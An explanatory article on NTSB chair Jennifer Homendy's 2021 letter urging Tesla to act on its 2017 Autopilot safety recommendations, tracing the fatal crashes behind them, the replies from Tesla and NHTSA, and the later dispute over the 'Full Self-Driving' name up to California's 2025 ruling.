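# NTSB Chair Jennifer Homendy's 2021 letter to Elon Musk on Tesla's Autopilot recommendations

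## The crashes and recommendations behind the letter, 2016 to 2020

On 25 October 2021 Jennifer Homendy, chair of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), wrote to Elon Musk, chief executive of the electric-car maker Tesla. She asked him to act on two safety recommendations that the board had sent the company four years earlier and Tesla had never formally answered. Krisher (2021) reported in the Associated Press article *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate* that she mainly objected to Tesla giving customers its "Full Self-Driving" trial software without first correcting design faults behind three fatal crashes. All three involved Autopilot, Tesla's system for keeping a car in its lane and at a set speed.

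### The NTSB and NHTSA

The NTSB is an independent federal agency that investigates civil aviation accidents and the more significant accidents on roads, railways, waterways and pipelines. It determines the probable cause of each one and issues safety recommendations, which are numbered requests to a named recipient, but it cannot enforce them. Robert Sumwalt, then the board's chairman, told a Senate committee that the NTSB was "not a regulatory agency" and that it writes no operating standards and certifies no equipment (Sumwalt, 2019, *Highly Automated Vehicles*). It also does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. No law requires recipients to adopt its recommendations, but they adopt most of them, BloombergNEF noted in 2017.

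Unlike the NTSB, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal safety standards for vehicles and can demand a recall if it believes that a defect poses an unreasonable safety risk (Claims Journal, 2019). But no federal standard covered driver-assistance systems like Autopilot. A carmaker could design one and sell it when the company decided it was ready, and NHTSA would step in only if it found a defect.

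The U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Transportation to give a formal written reply to an NTSB recommendation within 90 days. Carmakers don't have this duty, but the board expects companies to reply within the same period. In its guidance for recipients, *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, the board offers to consider any alternative that achieves the same safety objective. It then records each recommendation as open or closed, and the response as acceptable or unacceptable.

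### Level 2 automation and the operational design domain

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the system both steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. From Level 3 upward, the system monitors the road. Autopilot was a Level 2 system. It combined cruise control that slowed for traffic ahead with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane.

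An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a manufacturer intends an automated system to work, such as the type of road, the weather, the light, the speed range and the clarity of the lane markings. In its 2016 owner's manual, Tesla told drivers to use Autosteer "only on highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver". A limited-access road is one that vehicles enter and leave by ramps, so no traffic crosses it. The car did not enforce this restriction, and once the cruise control was on, Autosteer would engage wherever the car could detect lane markings.

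### The Williston crash

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown, a 40-year-old from Ohio, was driving a Tesla Model S east on US Highway 27A near Williston, Florida. A tractor-trailer coming the other way turned left across his lanes. The car struck the side of the trailer at 74 mph, in a 65 mph zone, and passed underneath it. The impact sheared off the roof and killed Brown. The truck driver was unhurt.

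Investigators reconstructed the trip from data stored in the car and published the result in the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). Brown had been on the road for 41 minutes, 37 of them under Autopilot. In that time the system detected his hands on the wheel seven times, for 25 seconds in all. At one point it detected no hands for nearly six minutes. It displayed "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times and followed six of those warnings with a chime. It never sounded the second, louder chime, so Brown was evidently touching the wheel in time to reset the sequence. His last action, 1 minute 51 seconds before the impact, was to raise the cruising speed to 74 mph. He did not brake or steer after that.

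The car did not brake either. Tesla had designed its collision warning and emergency braking to recognise vehicles ahead in the same lane, and neither responded to a trailer crossing the road. NHTSA surveyed a dozen manufacturers and found that none had designed the emergency braking in their cars, up to the 2016 model year, to stop for crossing traffic. It opened a defect investigation after the crash and closed it in January 2017 without identifying a defect.

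The NTSB did not dispute that the equipment had worked as Tesla designed it, and was more interested in why Brown had not reacted. The road was straight, the weather was clear, and the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. The board found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with Brown's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It listed Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because it let him disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against. Investigators could not determine why he was inattentive.

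### From the crash to the two recommendations

Brown had used Autopilot on two roads that day. State Road 24 has two lanes and no central divider. Highway 27A is divided where he crashed, but side roads and private driveways open onto it. Neither is a limited-access road, so by Tesla's description Autosteer was not suitable for either.

Tesla's software could already tell such roads apart. It classed State Road 24 as "non-preferred" and held the car to 5 mph above the speed limit there, while it classed Highway 27A as "preferred" and would have allowed speeds of up to 90 mph. Tesla used the classification to cap the car's speed but not to decide whether Autopilot should be available. The board concluded that the risk of misuse would remain as long as such systems did not restrict their own use to suitable conditions. The board considered design domains just as important at Level 2 as at higher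 levels, since a Level 2 system has more limitations. In a concurring statement, board member Christopher Hart added that very few owners read the manual.

In response, the board issued Safety Recommendation H-17-41 to Tesla and five other makers of Level 2 cars: Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo. The board asked them to build in safeguards that limit the use of an automated control system to the conditions for which they designed it.

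The recommendation is based on each company's own design limits, which may concern weather or speed as much as the road, and it doesn't specify a type of road. Press accounts often shorten it to a demand that Tesla confine Autopilot to highways, as in Jalopnik's *Are The Feds Actually Thinking About Regulating Tesla?* (2021). A "highways only" rule could have left Autopilot available on Highway 27A, where Brown died in the Williston crash, because that road is arguably a highway, as Hart remarked.

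The other recommendation, H-17-42, deals with driver attention. Autopilot measured torque, the turning force that hands exert on the steering wheel, to judge whether a driver was engaged, and the weight of resting hands was enough to register. The board called this a poor substitute for measuring attention, because driving is mainly a visual task and a person can hold the wheel while looking at something else. It cited research going back to the early 1990s showing that people are bad at supervising automation and at any task that calls for passive vigilance, which Level 2 automation requires of drivers.

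By the board's reasoning, the 25 seconds also do not prove that Brown was looking away, because the position of a driver's hands does not show whether he is watching the road. The stronger evidence that he was not paying attention is that he made no attempt to brake or steer with a truck in plain view.

The timing of the warnings made the weakness worse. Above 45 mph, Brown's car first warned the driver after one to five minutes without hands on the wheel. At lower speeds, it gave no warning unless it was taking a sharp enough curve. Touching the wheel reset the warning sequence, and a driver could do this as often as he liked. For comparison, the board cited a United Nations regulation, due to take effect in 2018, that would require lane-keeping systems to warn after 15 seconds and switch off after a minute.

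In H-17-42, the board therefore asked the same six manufacturers to develop a more effective way to sense the driver's level of engagement and to alert the driver when it is too low. The recommendation does not require a camera, though the board described several eye- and head-tracking systems then in use or forthcoming. Cadillac's Super Cruise, for example, tracked the driver's head position with a small infrared camera on the steering column. The board also listed models from Infiniti, Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Audi and Volvo that relied on steering-wheel torque, as Tesla's did.

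Tesla had by then updated Autopilot, in September 2016, to shorten the time before the first warning to two or three minutes at speeds above 45 mph and to lock drivers out of Autosteer for up to an hour after three warnings. The board noted the update but made both requests anyway. Drivers could still turn Autopilot on wherever the lane markings were good enough, and the system still relied on steering-wheel torque to monitor them.

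### Mountain View and Delray Beach

Two more drivers died in the next three years. On 23 March 2018 Walter Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer, was driving his Tesla Model X on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot engaged. The car moved left into the paved wedge between the main lanes and an exit ramp and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. An earlier crash had disabled the cushion meant to absorb such an impact. According to Claims Journal, Huang had complained that Autopilot kept veering towards the same spot, and the car's data showed it had done so twice before, once only four days before he died.

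The NTSB determined in *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* that the probable cause was Autopilot steering the car into the wedge, because of the system's limitations, and Huang's failure to respond. It attributed that failure to overreliance on Autopilot and to distraction, probably by a game on his phone. It named the car's ineffective monitoring of driver engagement as a contributing factor, repeating the finding behind H-17-42. The case is less relevant to H-17-41, because a restriction by road type would probably not have stopped Huang from using Autosteer. He was on a multi-lane road with ramps and an interchange, the sort of road for which Tesla intended it.

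The crash in Delray Beach, Florida, resembled the Williston crash much more closely. Early on 1 March 2019, a truck pulled out of a farm's private driveway and began to cross US Highway 441 at about 11 mph. A Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot hit its trailer at 69 mph and lost its roof, killing the 50-year-old driver, who had not braked or swerved. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* again gives the probable cause as a truck driver's failure to yield combined with a car driver's overreliance on automation. The board listed two contributing factors, a design that let the driver disengage from driving and, more plainly than in 2017, Tesla's failure to limit the system to the conditions it was designed for.

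The crash supports H-17-41 better than it supports H-17-42. The system had registered no force on the wheel for 7.7 seconds before the impact, according to the board's text as reposted by the AI Incident Database (2020). IMPO's *NTSB Blames Drivers, Tesla, Lax Regulations in Florida Crash* reported that Tesla told investigators this was too short to trigger a warning. Even the 15-second European rule would not have triggered one. A camera might have caught the driver looking away, but he could not have used Autopilot there at all if it had been kept off roads with cross traffic.

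The board also investigated a nonfatal crash near Los Angeles in January 2018, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit the back of a parked fire truck. It again criticised a design that let the driver stop paying attention.

### Tesla's replies

On the day the board adopted its Williston findings, Sumwalt said that "system safeguards were lacking" (Fortune, 2017). Tesla first responded publicly in a press statement, carried in AFP's *Tesla system partly to blame in fatal 2016 crash* (2017), saying that it appreciated the analysis and would "evaluate their recommendations as we continue to evolve our technology". It also said that Autopilot made driving safer, citing an NHTSA finding of a 40 percent reduction in accident rates. The board formally issued the two recommendations on 28 September 2017, and the press statement did not count as a reply to them.

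Relations between the NTSB and Tesla broke down over the Mountain View crash. The NTSB lets companies take part in its investigations as "parties", which lend technical staff and sign an agreement not to release information about the crash themselves. Tesla's representative had signed this agreement, but Tesla published crash data anyway. On 2 April 2018 Musk defended this on Twitter, writing that he respected the NTSB but that "NHTSA regulates cars, not NTSB, which is an advisory body" (Fortune, 2018). He was right that the NTSB does not regulate cars, but that had no bearing on the agreement.

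Sumwalt explained the rules to Musk by telephone on 6 April, and Musk said that Tesla wished to remain a party to the investigation. Around 10 April the company issued another statement, this time faulting Huang. Late on 11 April Tesla announced that it had withdrawn, and the next day the NTSB said that it had revoked Tesla's status, according to a second Fortune (2018) account. In a letter to Musk, the NTSB (2018) said that it had revoked the status because Tesla's latest statement was incomplete and speculated about the cause of the crash, and that Sumwalt had told him of the revocation by telephone on 11 April. The split covered only this investigation, and Sumwalt said in the same letter that he looked forward to working with Tesla on two others.

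Tesla responded to the substance of H-17-41 during the Mountain View investigation rather than in a reply to the recommendation itself. It told the NTSB that limits on the operational design domain do not apply to Level 2 systems, because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". Sumwalt compared this with the replies of the other five manufacturers, which all described steps they were taking. Tesla's position has some logic, since the driver of a Level 2 car is responsible for it at all times, but it is hard to reconcile with the company's own manual, which lists where drivers should not use Autopilot. It also assumes an attentive driver, while the board's case rested on evidence that such systems tend to make drivers inattentive.

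In February 2020, as the board prepared to meet on the Mountain View crash, its spokesman Chris O'Neil said that Tesla had not formally corresponded with the officials who track recommendations. "It's not the norm," he told Claims Journal. Other carmakers, including Volkswagen, Nissan and BMW, had explained how their systems kept drivers engaged, and the board had found their answers acceptable. O'Neil acknowledged that Tesla was in regular contact with crash investigators and had given them information about its systems, but said this did not replace a formal response. At the meeting, the board repeated seven earlier recommendations to Tesla, NHTSA and others, CollisionWeek (2020) reported.

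A year later the NTSB (2021) listed H-17-41 and H-17-42 as "Open—Acceptable Response" for the other manufacturers and "Open—Unacceptable Response" for Tesla. According to an archived page of NTSB definitions, the board has used the second label for recipients that argue against a recommendation without persuading the board and for those that fail to act in good time; Tesla matched both descriptions.

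### NHTSA's reply

The board also blamed the regulator. Along with its requests to manufacturers, it had sent NHTSA a companion recommendation, H-17-38, to develop a method of verifying that Level 2 cars have the safeguards described in H-17-41. NHTSA (2018) replied that it had "no current plans" to do so and would use its existing authority if it found a pattern of safety defects. It asked the board to close the recommendation as acceptably answered. The board refused, and Sumwalt told the Senate that NHTSA's approach was reactive and misguided. In the Delray Beach case, the board listed NHTSA's failure to develop such a method as a contributing factor in the crash.

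After the Mountain View investigation the board asked again, and this time NHTSA (2020) gave reasons in its reply. It said that design conditions vary in many ways, from lighting to traffic, that Level 2 systems differ widely, and that manufacturers change them through software updates after sale. Federal standards must by law be objective and practicable, and NHTSA saw no practical way to write one test for every system in every condition. For example, a test track could not reveal the other limits of a car that operates only on mapped roads. NHTSA also argued, much as Tesla had, that driver assistance inherently relies on an attentive driver to manage the conditions. It added that it had not determined that a defect investigation of Autopilot was warranted.

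The practical objections to a universal test are serious, and H-17-38 is worded broadly enough to invite them, but they are weaker against the failure the board had documented. In Williston and Delray Beach, the relevant condition was the type of road, which Tesla's software had been reading from map data since at least 2016. NHTSA's reliance on its defect powers also raised a question about its own 2016 guidance. In that guidance, the agency had written that a system may pose an unreasonable risk if it fails to allow for a distracted driver who must suddenly retake control. The NTSB quoted that passage to NHTSA in February 2021, in a formal comment on proposed rules for automated vehicles. In the same comment, the board warned that Tesla, which had by then released a beta version of Full Self-Driving, was testing the software on public roads with little oversight.

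## What the letter of October 2021 said

Homendy had succeeded Sumwalt as chair earlier in 2021. Much of her letter to Musk repeated complaints Sumwalt had made at the Mountain View hearing and in the board's comment to NHTSA that February, but Tesla was now offering more ambitious software to a growing number of customers.

### Tesla and the regulators in autumn 2021

Tesla had released the Full Self-Driving (FSD) beta in October 2020 to a limited number of employees and customers. According to a letter from NHTSA (2021) to the company, the beta could drive to a destination the driver chose, respond to stop signs and traffic signals, and turn at intersections on ordinary streets. It was still a Level 2 system. The NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021), its February submission on automated vehicles, quoted Tesla's disclaimer that the features "require active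 driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous".

In September 2021, Musk announced that owners would be able to request the city-driving software, Green Car Reports reported. On 14 October, he said on Twitter that a new version would go to drivers with high safety scores, which Tesla's cars calculated from their owners' driving, according to Popular Science.

That version, 10.3, lasted less than a day. Tesla described what happened in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), which it filed with NHTSA. It sent out the software late on Saturday 23 October, and by the next morning owners were reporting false collision warnings and unexpected automatic braking. Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. On the others it restored an earlier version, switched off collision warning and emergency braking, or did both. Engineers traced the fault to a communication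 failure between two computer chips when one woke from a low-power state. Tesla began sending out a corrected version on Monday 25 October, the day of Homendy's letter, and decided the next day to recall 11,728 cars. It had 39 customer reports that might relate to the fault and knew of no crashes or injuries.

Critics told Krisher that such episodes showed Tesla was testing software on public roads without proper simulation and internal checks. Homendy's two requests were for a limit on where the software operates and a better check on the driver's attention. Neither would have removed the fault, though drivers do need to pay attention in a car that may brake for no reason.

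NHTSA had been formally investigating Autopilot since August 2021, when it cited 12 crashes in which Teslas using the system hit parked police and fire vehicles. The crashes injured at least 17 people and killed one. The investigation covered 765,000 cars from model years 2014 to 2021. Most of the crashes happened after dark, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal.

On 31 August NHTSA sent Tesla an 11-page letter of questions. It asked how Autopilot detects a crash scene, how Tesla ensures that drivers are paying attention, and where the system can operate. The NTSB had raised the last two matters in 2017. Mihalascu (2021), in *Tesla Submits Partial Response In NHTSA Probe But It's Confidential*, reported that Tesla had sent a partial answer and asked the agency to keep all of it confidential. NHTSA disclosed this on 25 October, hours before news of Homendy's letter.

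Tesla also had two sets of questions from NHTSA to answer by 1 November. NHTSA asked why Tesla had not filed a recall when it updated Autopilot over the internet in late September to recognise parked emergency vehicles better. Fortune (2021) reported that the agency told Tesla a manufacturer must file a recall whenever such an update mitigates a defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk. NHTSA also ordered Tesla to hand over any non-disclosure agreements with users of the FSD beta, because they might discourage people from reporting safety problems. Tesla could face civil penalties of up to $22,992 a day if it failed to answer that order, whereas Homendy could attach no penalty to her letter.

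### What Homendy wrote

The NTSB and Tesla had quarreled over crash data in 2018, but Homendy thanked the company for cooperating with two current investigations, into fatal crashes in Spring, Texas, and Coral Gables, Florida, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*. She was, however, "deeply concerned" that Tesla had not acted on the recommendations.

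In the Spring crash, on 17 April 2021, a Model S left a residential road, hit a drainage culvert, a raised manhole and a tree, and caught fire, killing both occupants. Police said at first that nobody had been in the driver's seat, and Musk disputed on Twitter that Autopilot had been on. The conflicting reports were a particular concern in a letter published by Senator Blumenthal's office (2021). On 21 October, four days before Homendy wrote, the NTSB (2021) announced that both front seats had been occupied and that the car had reached 67 mph in the last five seconds. The announcement did not mention Autopilot, and the investigation was still open. Homendy therefore did not use the crash as evidence against Autopilot, and mentioned it only to thank Tesla.

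Homendy then turned to the recommendations of 28 September 2017, which the Williston crash had prompted. According to Krisher's summary, she wrote that the driver had used Autopilot on roads where it was not designed to operate safely and that the system had not effectively monitored his attention. The five other carmakers had replied and described what they would do. "Tesla is the only manufacturer that did not officially respond to us," she wrote (AFP, in IndustryWeek, 2021). Hawkins (2021), in *Tesla keeps ignoring the government’s requests to fix Autopilot*, added that the other five had replied within the board's 90-day window. He also noted that Tesla had made Autopilot's hands-off alerts more frequent, which the board did not count as a reply.

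Homendy then discussed later crashes and rejected Tesla's argument that a Level 2 system needs no limits on where it operates. She reminded Musk of his statement that "safety is always the primary design requirement for a Tesla". She thought Tesla undercut that claim by letting owners request the beta "without first addressing the very design shortcomings" behind the fatal crashes. She wrote that the NTSB had long supported technology that prevents crashes, but that companies must introduce it with the safety of all road users in mind. She concluded by inviting Musk to "complete action" on the two recommendations if he was "serious about putting safety front and center".

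Homendy criticised Tesla for widening access to the beta before making the repairs. Her request was narrower. She asked Tesla to act on H-17-41, which concerns the conditions of use, and H-17-42, which concerns the driver's attention. The passages that AP, Reuters and AFP reported contain no demand that Tesla withdraw the beta or recall any cars. But she wanted more than a formal response, which would have ended Tesla's silence without changing its cars. To complete action on the recommendations, Tesla had to build the safeguards or satisfy the board with an alternative.

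Homendy used the product's name in the phrase "Full Self-Driving Beta technology", but she did not object to it in any of the reported passages. She had called the name misleading in an interview the month before, and some articles, including Hawkins's, covered the interview and the letter together.

### Driver responsibility and design limits

Tesla argued that because the driver is responsible for a Level 2 car, the driver also decides where it is acceptable to use the system, and that limits on the operational design domain do not apply.

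Nobody disputed that the driver is responsible, and the board had itself blamed inattentive drivers in all three fatal crashes. But it does not follow that the system has no limits. The board had pointed out in its February comments that this claim contradicts SAE's own guidance, which treats the design domain of a Level 2 system as limited. A driver may choose where to switch Autosteer on, but that choice does not make the software able to handle cross traffic.

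Homendy replied that, judging by the board's investigations of Tesla crashes, the "potential for misuse requires a system design change". On this view, telling drivers their responsibilities is not enough, because some will predictably neglect them and the manufacturer can reduce the opportunities for misuse. In support, the board could cite NHTSA's 2016 guidance, which says manufacturers should account for foreseeable misuse, particularly where a system relies on the driver to intervene.

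The word "misuse" covers both using Autopilot on an unsuitable road, which a driver may do deliberately, and no longer paying attention, which can happen without any decision. In its comments to NHTSA, the board explained that a system that works reliably for long periods can make its user complacent, so he may not respond when it fails. Tesla's argument that the driver decides is much more plausible for the choice of road than for attention, since a complacent driver may not notice that he needs to do anything differently.

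The crash investigations show that both kinds of misuse happened and that Autopilot's design permitted them. They can't show how common either was, because investigators began with crashes and did not sample ordinary trips. They also can't settle whether Autopilot prevented more crashes than it contributed to, as Tesla maintained. If Autopilot did make driving safer on some roads outside its design domain, switching it off there would make driving less safe. To show that it did, Tesla would need evidence from those roads, not an average over all driving. Homendy's case does not depend on Autopilot being dangerous overall, because a system can be beneficial on balance and still have a fault that its maker could correct.

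### Whether the safeguards would have prevented the crashes

The Delray Beach crash is the strongest evidence for limiting where drivers can use Autopilot. About 34 intersections and private driveways opened onto a five-mile stretch of the highway, according to Engadget's *NTSB criticizes Tesla Autopilot design in Model 3 crash report* (2020). Tesla found that Autopilot had not treated the truck as a threat because the company had designed the system for limited-access highways, where crossing traffic is not a concern. If Autopilot had been unavailable there, the driver would have had to steer himself. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to take evasive action.

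This does not quite prove that he would have lived, since people who steer for themselves also get distracted and the truck driver would still have failed to yield. But the board attributed the car driver's inattention to overreliance on automation, and he could not have relied on a system that would not switch on. The same reasoning applies to Joshua Brown's crash in Williston, which also happened on a road with cross traffic.

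Limiting Autopilot by road type would not have prevented the Mountain View crash, because the system would still have been available to Walter Huang. Recommendation H-17-41 could have helped only if Tesla had defined the conditions for using Autopilot more narrowly, for instance by excluding places where the software had trouble with lane markings. Better driver monitoring is more relevant, since a camera might have detected that he was looking down at his phone. The camera would have prevented the crash only if the warning had come early enough and he had heeded it.

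Monitoring might also have helped in the two Florida crashes, though this is less certain. Nobody can say what a camera would have detected in Williston, and in Delray Beach the outcome would have depended on how quickly a better system reacted in the last few seconds. Limiting Autopilot by road type would probably have changed two of the three crashes, while better monitoring could have changed all three but was not certain to prevent any.

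NHTSA was investigating Tesla crashes involving emergency vehicles. Krisher described the agency as examining how Autopilot responds to emergency vehicles parked on highways, and Tesla intended Autopilot for use on some highways. Restricting it to suitable roads would therefore do little to prevent such crashes. Driver monitoring and better detection of parked vehicles would matter more. A limit on use in the dark might also help if Tesla counted darkness as outside the design domain.

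The FSD beta also complicates Homendy's first request. In H-17-41, the NTSB asked manufacturers to limit a system to the conditions it was designed for. Tesla designed the beta for city streets, so the recommendation would not have kept it off them, but Tesla would have had to define the conditions the beta could handle and prevent its use elsewhere. H-17-42 became, if anything, more pressing, because a city driver has to watch for pedestrians, cyclists and cross traffic while supervising software that is still being tested. Homendy's criticism is strongest here, because Tesla was extending driver assistance to more demanding roads before it had satisfied the board that it could keep drivers attentive on simpler ones.

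### Errors in the press coverage

Several news reports attributed more to Homendy than her quoted words support. Hawkins wrote that, according to her letter, Tesla's failure to respond had "led to additional crashes and further safety lapses". In the passages quoted from the letter, she blamed the crashes on design shortcomings and criticised Tesla's silence separately. A reply that promised nothing would have left Autopilot as it was. In its February comments, the board had blamed the Delray Beach crash on Tesla's lack of appropriate safeguards and NHTSA's inaction, without mentioning the missing reply. The Williston crash happened before the recommendations existed, so Tesla's failure to answer or act on them cannot have caused it. Jalopnik more accurately reported that a nearly identical crash had occurred while Tesla had still not responded.

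The design flaws Homendy complained about were in Autopilot. Asia Business Daily's *US National Transportation Safety Board Criticizes Tesla for 'No Safety Measures'* wrongly places them in the FSD beta. All three fatal crashes happened before Tesla released the beta, and the board had not investigated a fatal crash involving it. She was concerned that Tesla had left known problems in the older system uncorrected while giving customers a more capable one.

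According to AFP's report in IndustryWeek, Homendy described the 2018 crash in California as another that happened on a road the system was not meant for. That description fits the Delray Beach crash but not the California one, which happened in Mountain View. AFP may have confused the two.

Coverage of the Spring crash was also confused. IET, the engineering institution's news service, reported that neither occupant had been at the wheel, although the NTSB had announced on 21 October, four days before the letter, that someone was in the driver's seat. Jalopnik reported that the board had ruled out Autopilot, which the announcement did not do.

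### Tesla's reaction

Tesla did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, and AP left messages with the company, which Krisher noted had disbanded its media relations department. Tesla often did not answer reporters, so its silence that day is weak evidence of how it received the letter. Musk posted on Twitter on 25 October, but the posts that Krisher reported were about version 10.3. He wrote that Tesla had fixed the problem, which he attributed to the car's power-saving mode interacting with the software.

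## The dispute over the name Full Self-Driving, 2021 to 2026

Homendy criticised the name in interviews, not in the letter. In September 2021, about five weeks before she wrote to Musk, she told the Wall Street Journal that calling the software "Full Self-Driving" was "misleading and irresponsible". She said Tesla "has clearly misled numerous people to misuse and abuse technology". She also objected to Tesla testing upgrades on public streets, according to Engadget's *NTSB head says Tesla must address 'basic safety issues' with semi-autonomous features*.

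Homendy returned to the subject on CNBC a day after the letter, according to *NTSB head calls Tesla's self driving feature 'misleading'* (Gupta, 2021). She said the software was not full self-driving unless Tesla meant that the driver was driving the car. She argued that if a company markets a product under that name and people misuse it, "you have a design flaw and you have to prevent that misuse" (quoted in Futurism's *NTSB Won't Let Me Be*).

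### Homendy's argument

Homendy told the Journal that consumers pay more attention to marketing than to warnings in the owner's manual or on a company's website, according to Green Car Reports' summary. She reasoned that the name "Full Self-Driving" suggests to them that the car drives itself, which leads some drivers to misuse the system. In her view, the manufacturer has a duty to stop them.

Her point about manuals was familiar at the NTSB, where Christopher Hart had written after the Williston crash that very few owners read them. The product also fell short of its name. Tesla had told California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that Autopilot was a Level 2 system. The technology site Wccftech pointed out that a car truly capable of "full self-driving" would be at Level 5, the top of the SAE scale. The Drive cited emails in which Tesla acknowledged that the city-driving beta would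 remain at Level 2.

It is harder to show that the name causes misuse. Homendy gave no figures in the remarks that news outlets quoted, and the board's crash investigations contain none. The board did not list a product name among the causes of the three fatal Autopilot crashes. The complacency it described could also affect a driver who knows exactly what the system is.

Homendy's conclusion on CNBC was more about design than wording. Renaming the product would not have addressed either of the board's recommendations, because a new name would not limit where the software operates or help the car detect that its driver has looked away.

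### Tesla's warnings and Musk's reply

Tesla's defenders thought Homendy had ignored what the company tells its drivers. CleanTechnica's *NTSB Chair Seems Overly Concerned About Tesla Terminology While Ignoring Warnings* (2021) made this objection the day after the Journal interview became news, citing the warnings and the "nags", the alerts that tell a driver to hold the wheel. Tesla made the same argument when it later had to defend its marketing in California. According to California Insider's *California Allows Tesla to Continue Sales in State for Now*, Tesla's lawyer told a hearing that the company had "never misled consumers" and had "clearly and consistently" explained that its cars need supervision.

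The car's warnings to keep hands on the wheel are a better answer to Homendy than the manual is. A driver can ignore a manual, but anyone who uses the system regularly will see the warnings and find it hard to keep believing that the car needs no driver. Joshua Brown's crash in Williston complicates both sides' arguments. The repeated warnings evidently didn't keep him attentive, but they make it unlikely that he had simply misunderstood what Tesla was selling.

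A buyer could also read "Full Self-Driving" as a promise of what the car would one day do. Fortune (2020) reported that Tesla and Musk had often predicted that the software would eventually let a car drive itself. This reading makes the name less plainly false, but hardly clearer. Fortune noted that systems designed to improve over time may add to drivers' confusion, since owners have to keep track of which abilities have arrived.

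Musk responded publicly to Homendy by posting her Wikipedia page on Twitter, according to Wccftech, but he gave no argument. Wccftech's headline reported that "trolls" then attacked the page. In October, Musk and Tesla fans criticised Missy Cummings, a Duke University professor whom NHTSA had just appointed as a safety adviser. McFarland reported in *Tesla fan attacks on government's new safety advisor are 'calculated'* that Homendy called the backlash a deliberate attempt to distract from questions about Tesla's technology.

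### Evidence on how names affect drivers

The best-known evidence comes from a 2019 survey, conducted before the dispute began. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, asked more than 2,000 drivers about five Level 2 systems. It gave them the names Autopilot, Super Cruise, ProPILOT Assist, Driving Assistant Plus and Traffic Jam Assist, but not the manufacturers. Forty-eight percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using Autopilot, compared with 33 percent or lower for each of the other names. Six percent thought it would be acceptable to nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3 percent for the others.

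Autopilot stood out even though all five systems required the driver to supervise. But many respondents had presumably heard of Autopilot, so their answers could reflect news stories or Tesla's reputation as well as the name. The institute also did not ask about "Full Self-Driving". That name is a bolder claim than "Autopilot", so it seems likely to raise expectations at least as much, but this is an inference from the survey, not a result.

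A 2020 experiment by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, the research arm of the American motoring organisation AAA, came closer to isolating a cause. The foundation described the same driver-assistance system to two groups under different invented names. One group learned about "AutonoDrive" in a briefing that stressed its capabilities, and the other learned about "DriveAssist" in a briefing that stressed its limits. The AutonoDrive group expected more of the system. Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive engineering, who was not directly involved, told Fortune that the results "shouldn't be very surprising", because an inflated name leads the driver to think the system may do more than it can. Since the name and the briefing changed together, the experiment cannot separate their effects, so it is better evidence for Homendy's broader complaint about marketing than for her complaint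 about the name.

A 2021 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that Tesla drivers watched the road less while Autopilot was on than after they switched it off. This supports the board's request for better driver monitoring. Wccftech credited the study with validating Homendy's view of the name, but the study did not test the name's effect, because every driver in it was using a system called Autopilot.

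A survey can show that a name changes what people expect of a car they may never have driven, but not whether owners still hold that belief after a month of alerts, act on it, or crash as a result. To find out whether the name contributes to crashes, researchers would have to compare crash rates for the same system, on similar roads, among drivers who knew it by different names. Homendy's claim that the name misleads people is well supported. Her claim that it leads them to misuse the car is plausible, but without such a comparison the effect remains unmeasured.

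### California's marketing case

The California DMV, which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, did not have to settle that question. It accused Tesla of misleading advertising, so it only had to show that the names gave consumers a false idea of the cars.

The disputed advertising was on Tesla's website in May 2021, four months before Homendy's interview. It used the labels "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla's cars could not do this then and still could not in late 2025, according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The department says it made its accusations against Tesla's manufacturer and dealer licences in November 2023.

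Tesla replied that the DMV had known about the names since the company introduced them, "Autopilot" in 2014 and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in 2016, and had allowed them. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023) reports that Tesla also claimed a First Amendment right to use the names. The DMV's delay may be a reason to treat the company leniently, but it doesn't affect whether the names mislead anyone.

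In June 2024 an administrative judge refused to dismiss the case but did not rule on its merits, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). California Insider reported that the judge accepted the state's argument that misleading terms could unlawfully attract customers even with disclaimers. Homendy had made a similar point about marketing and manuals.

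Administrative Law Judge Juliet Cox heard the case in Oakland over five days in July 2025. Liedtke's *California threatens Tesla with 30-day suspension of sales license* reported her conclusion that Tesla had used the two names deceptively for years. Electrek (2026) quoted her finding that the use of "Autopilot" followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". In describing the ambiguity as intentional, Cox went further than Homendy had.

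Cox proposed suspending both of Tesla's licences for 30 days. On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted her findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturer's licence and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended. It demanded no change to "Full Self-Driving Capability", because Tesla had already replaced that label with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". According to the DMV, Tesla made that change after the department's November 2023 accusations, but the DMV does not state that the accusations caused it.

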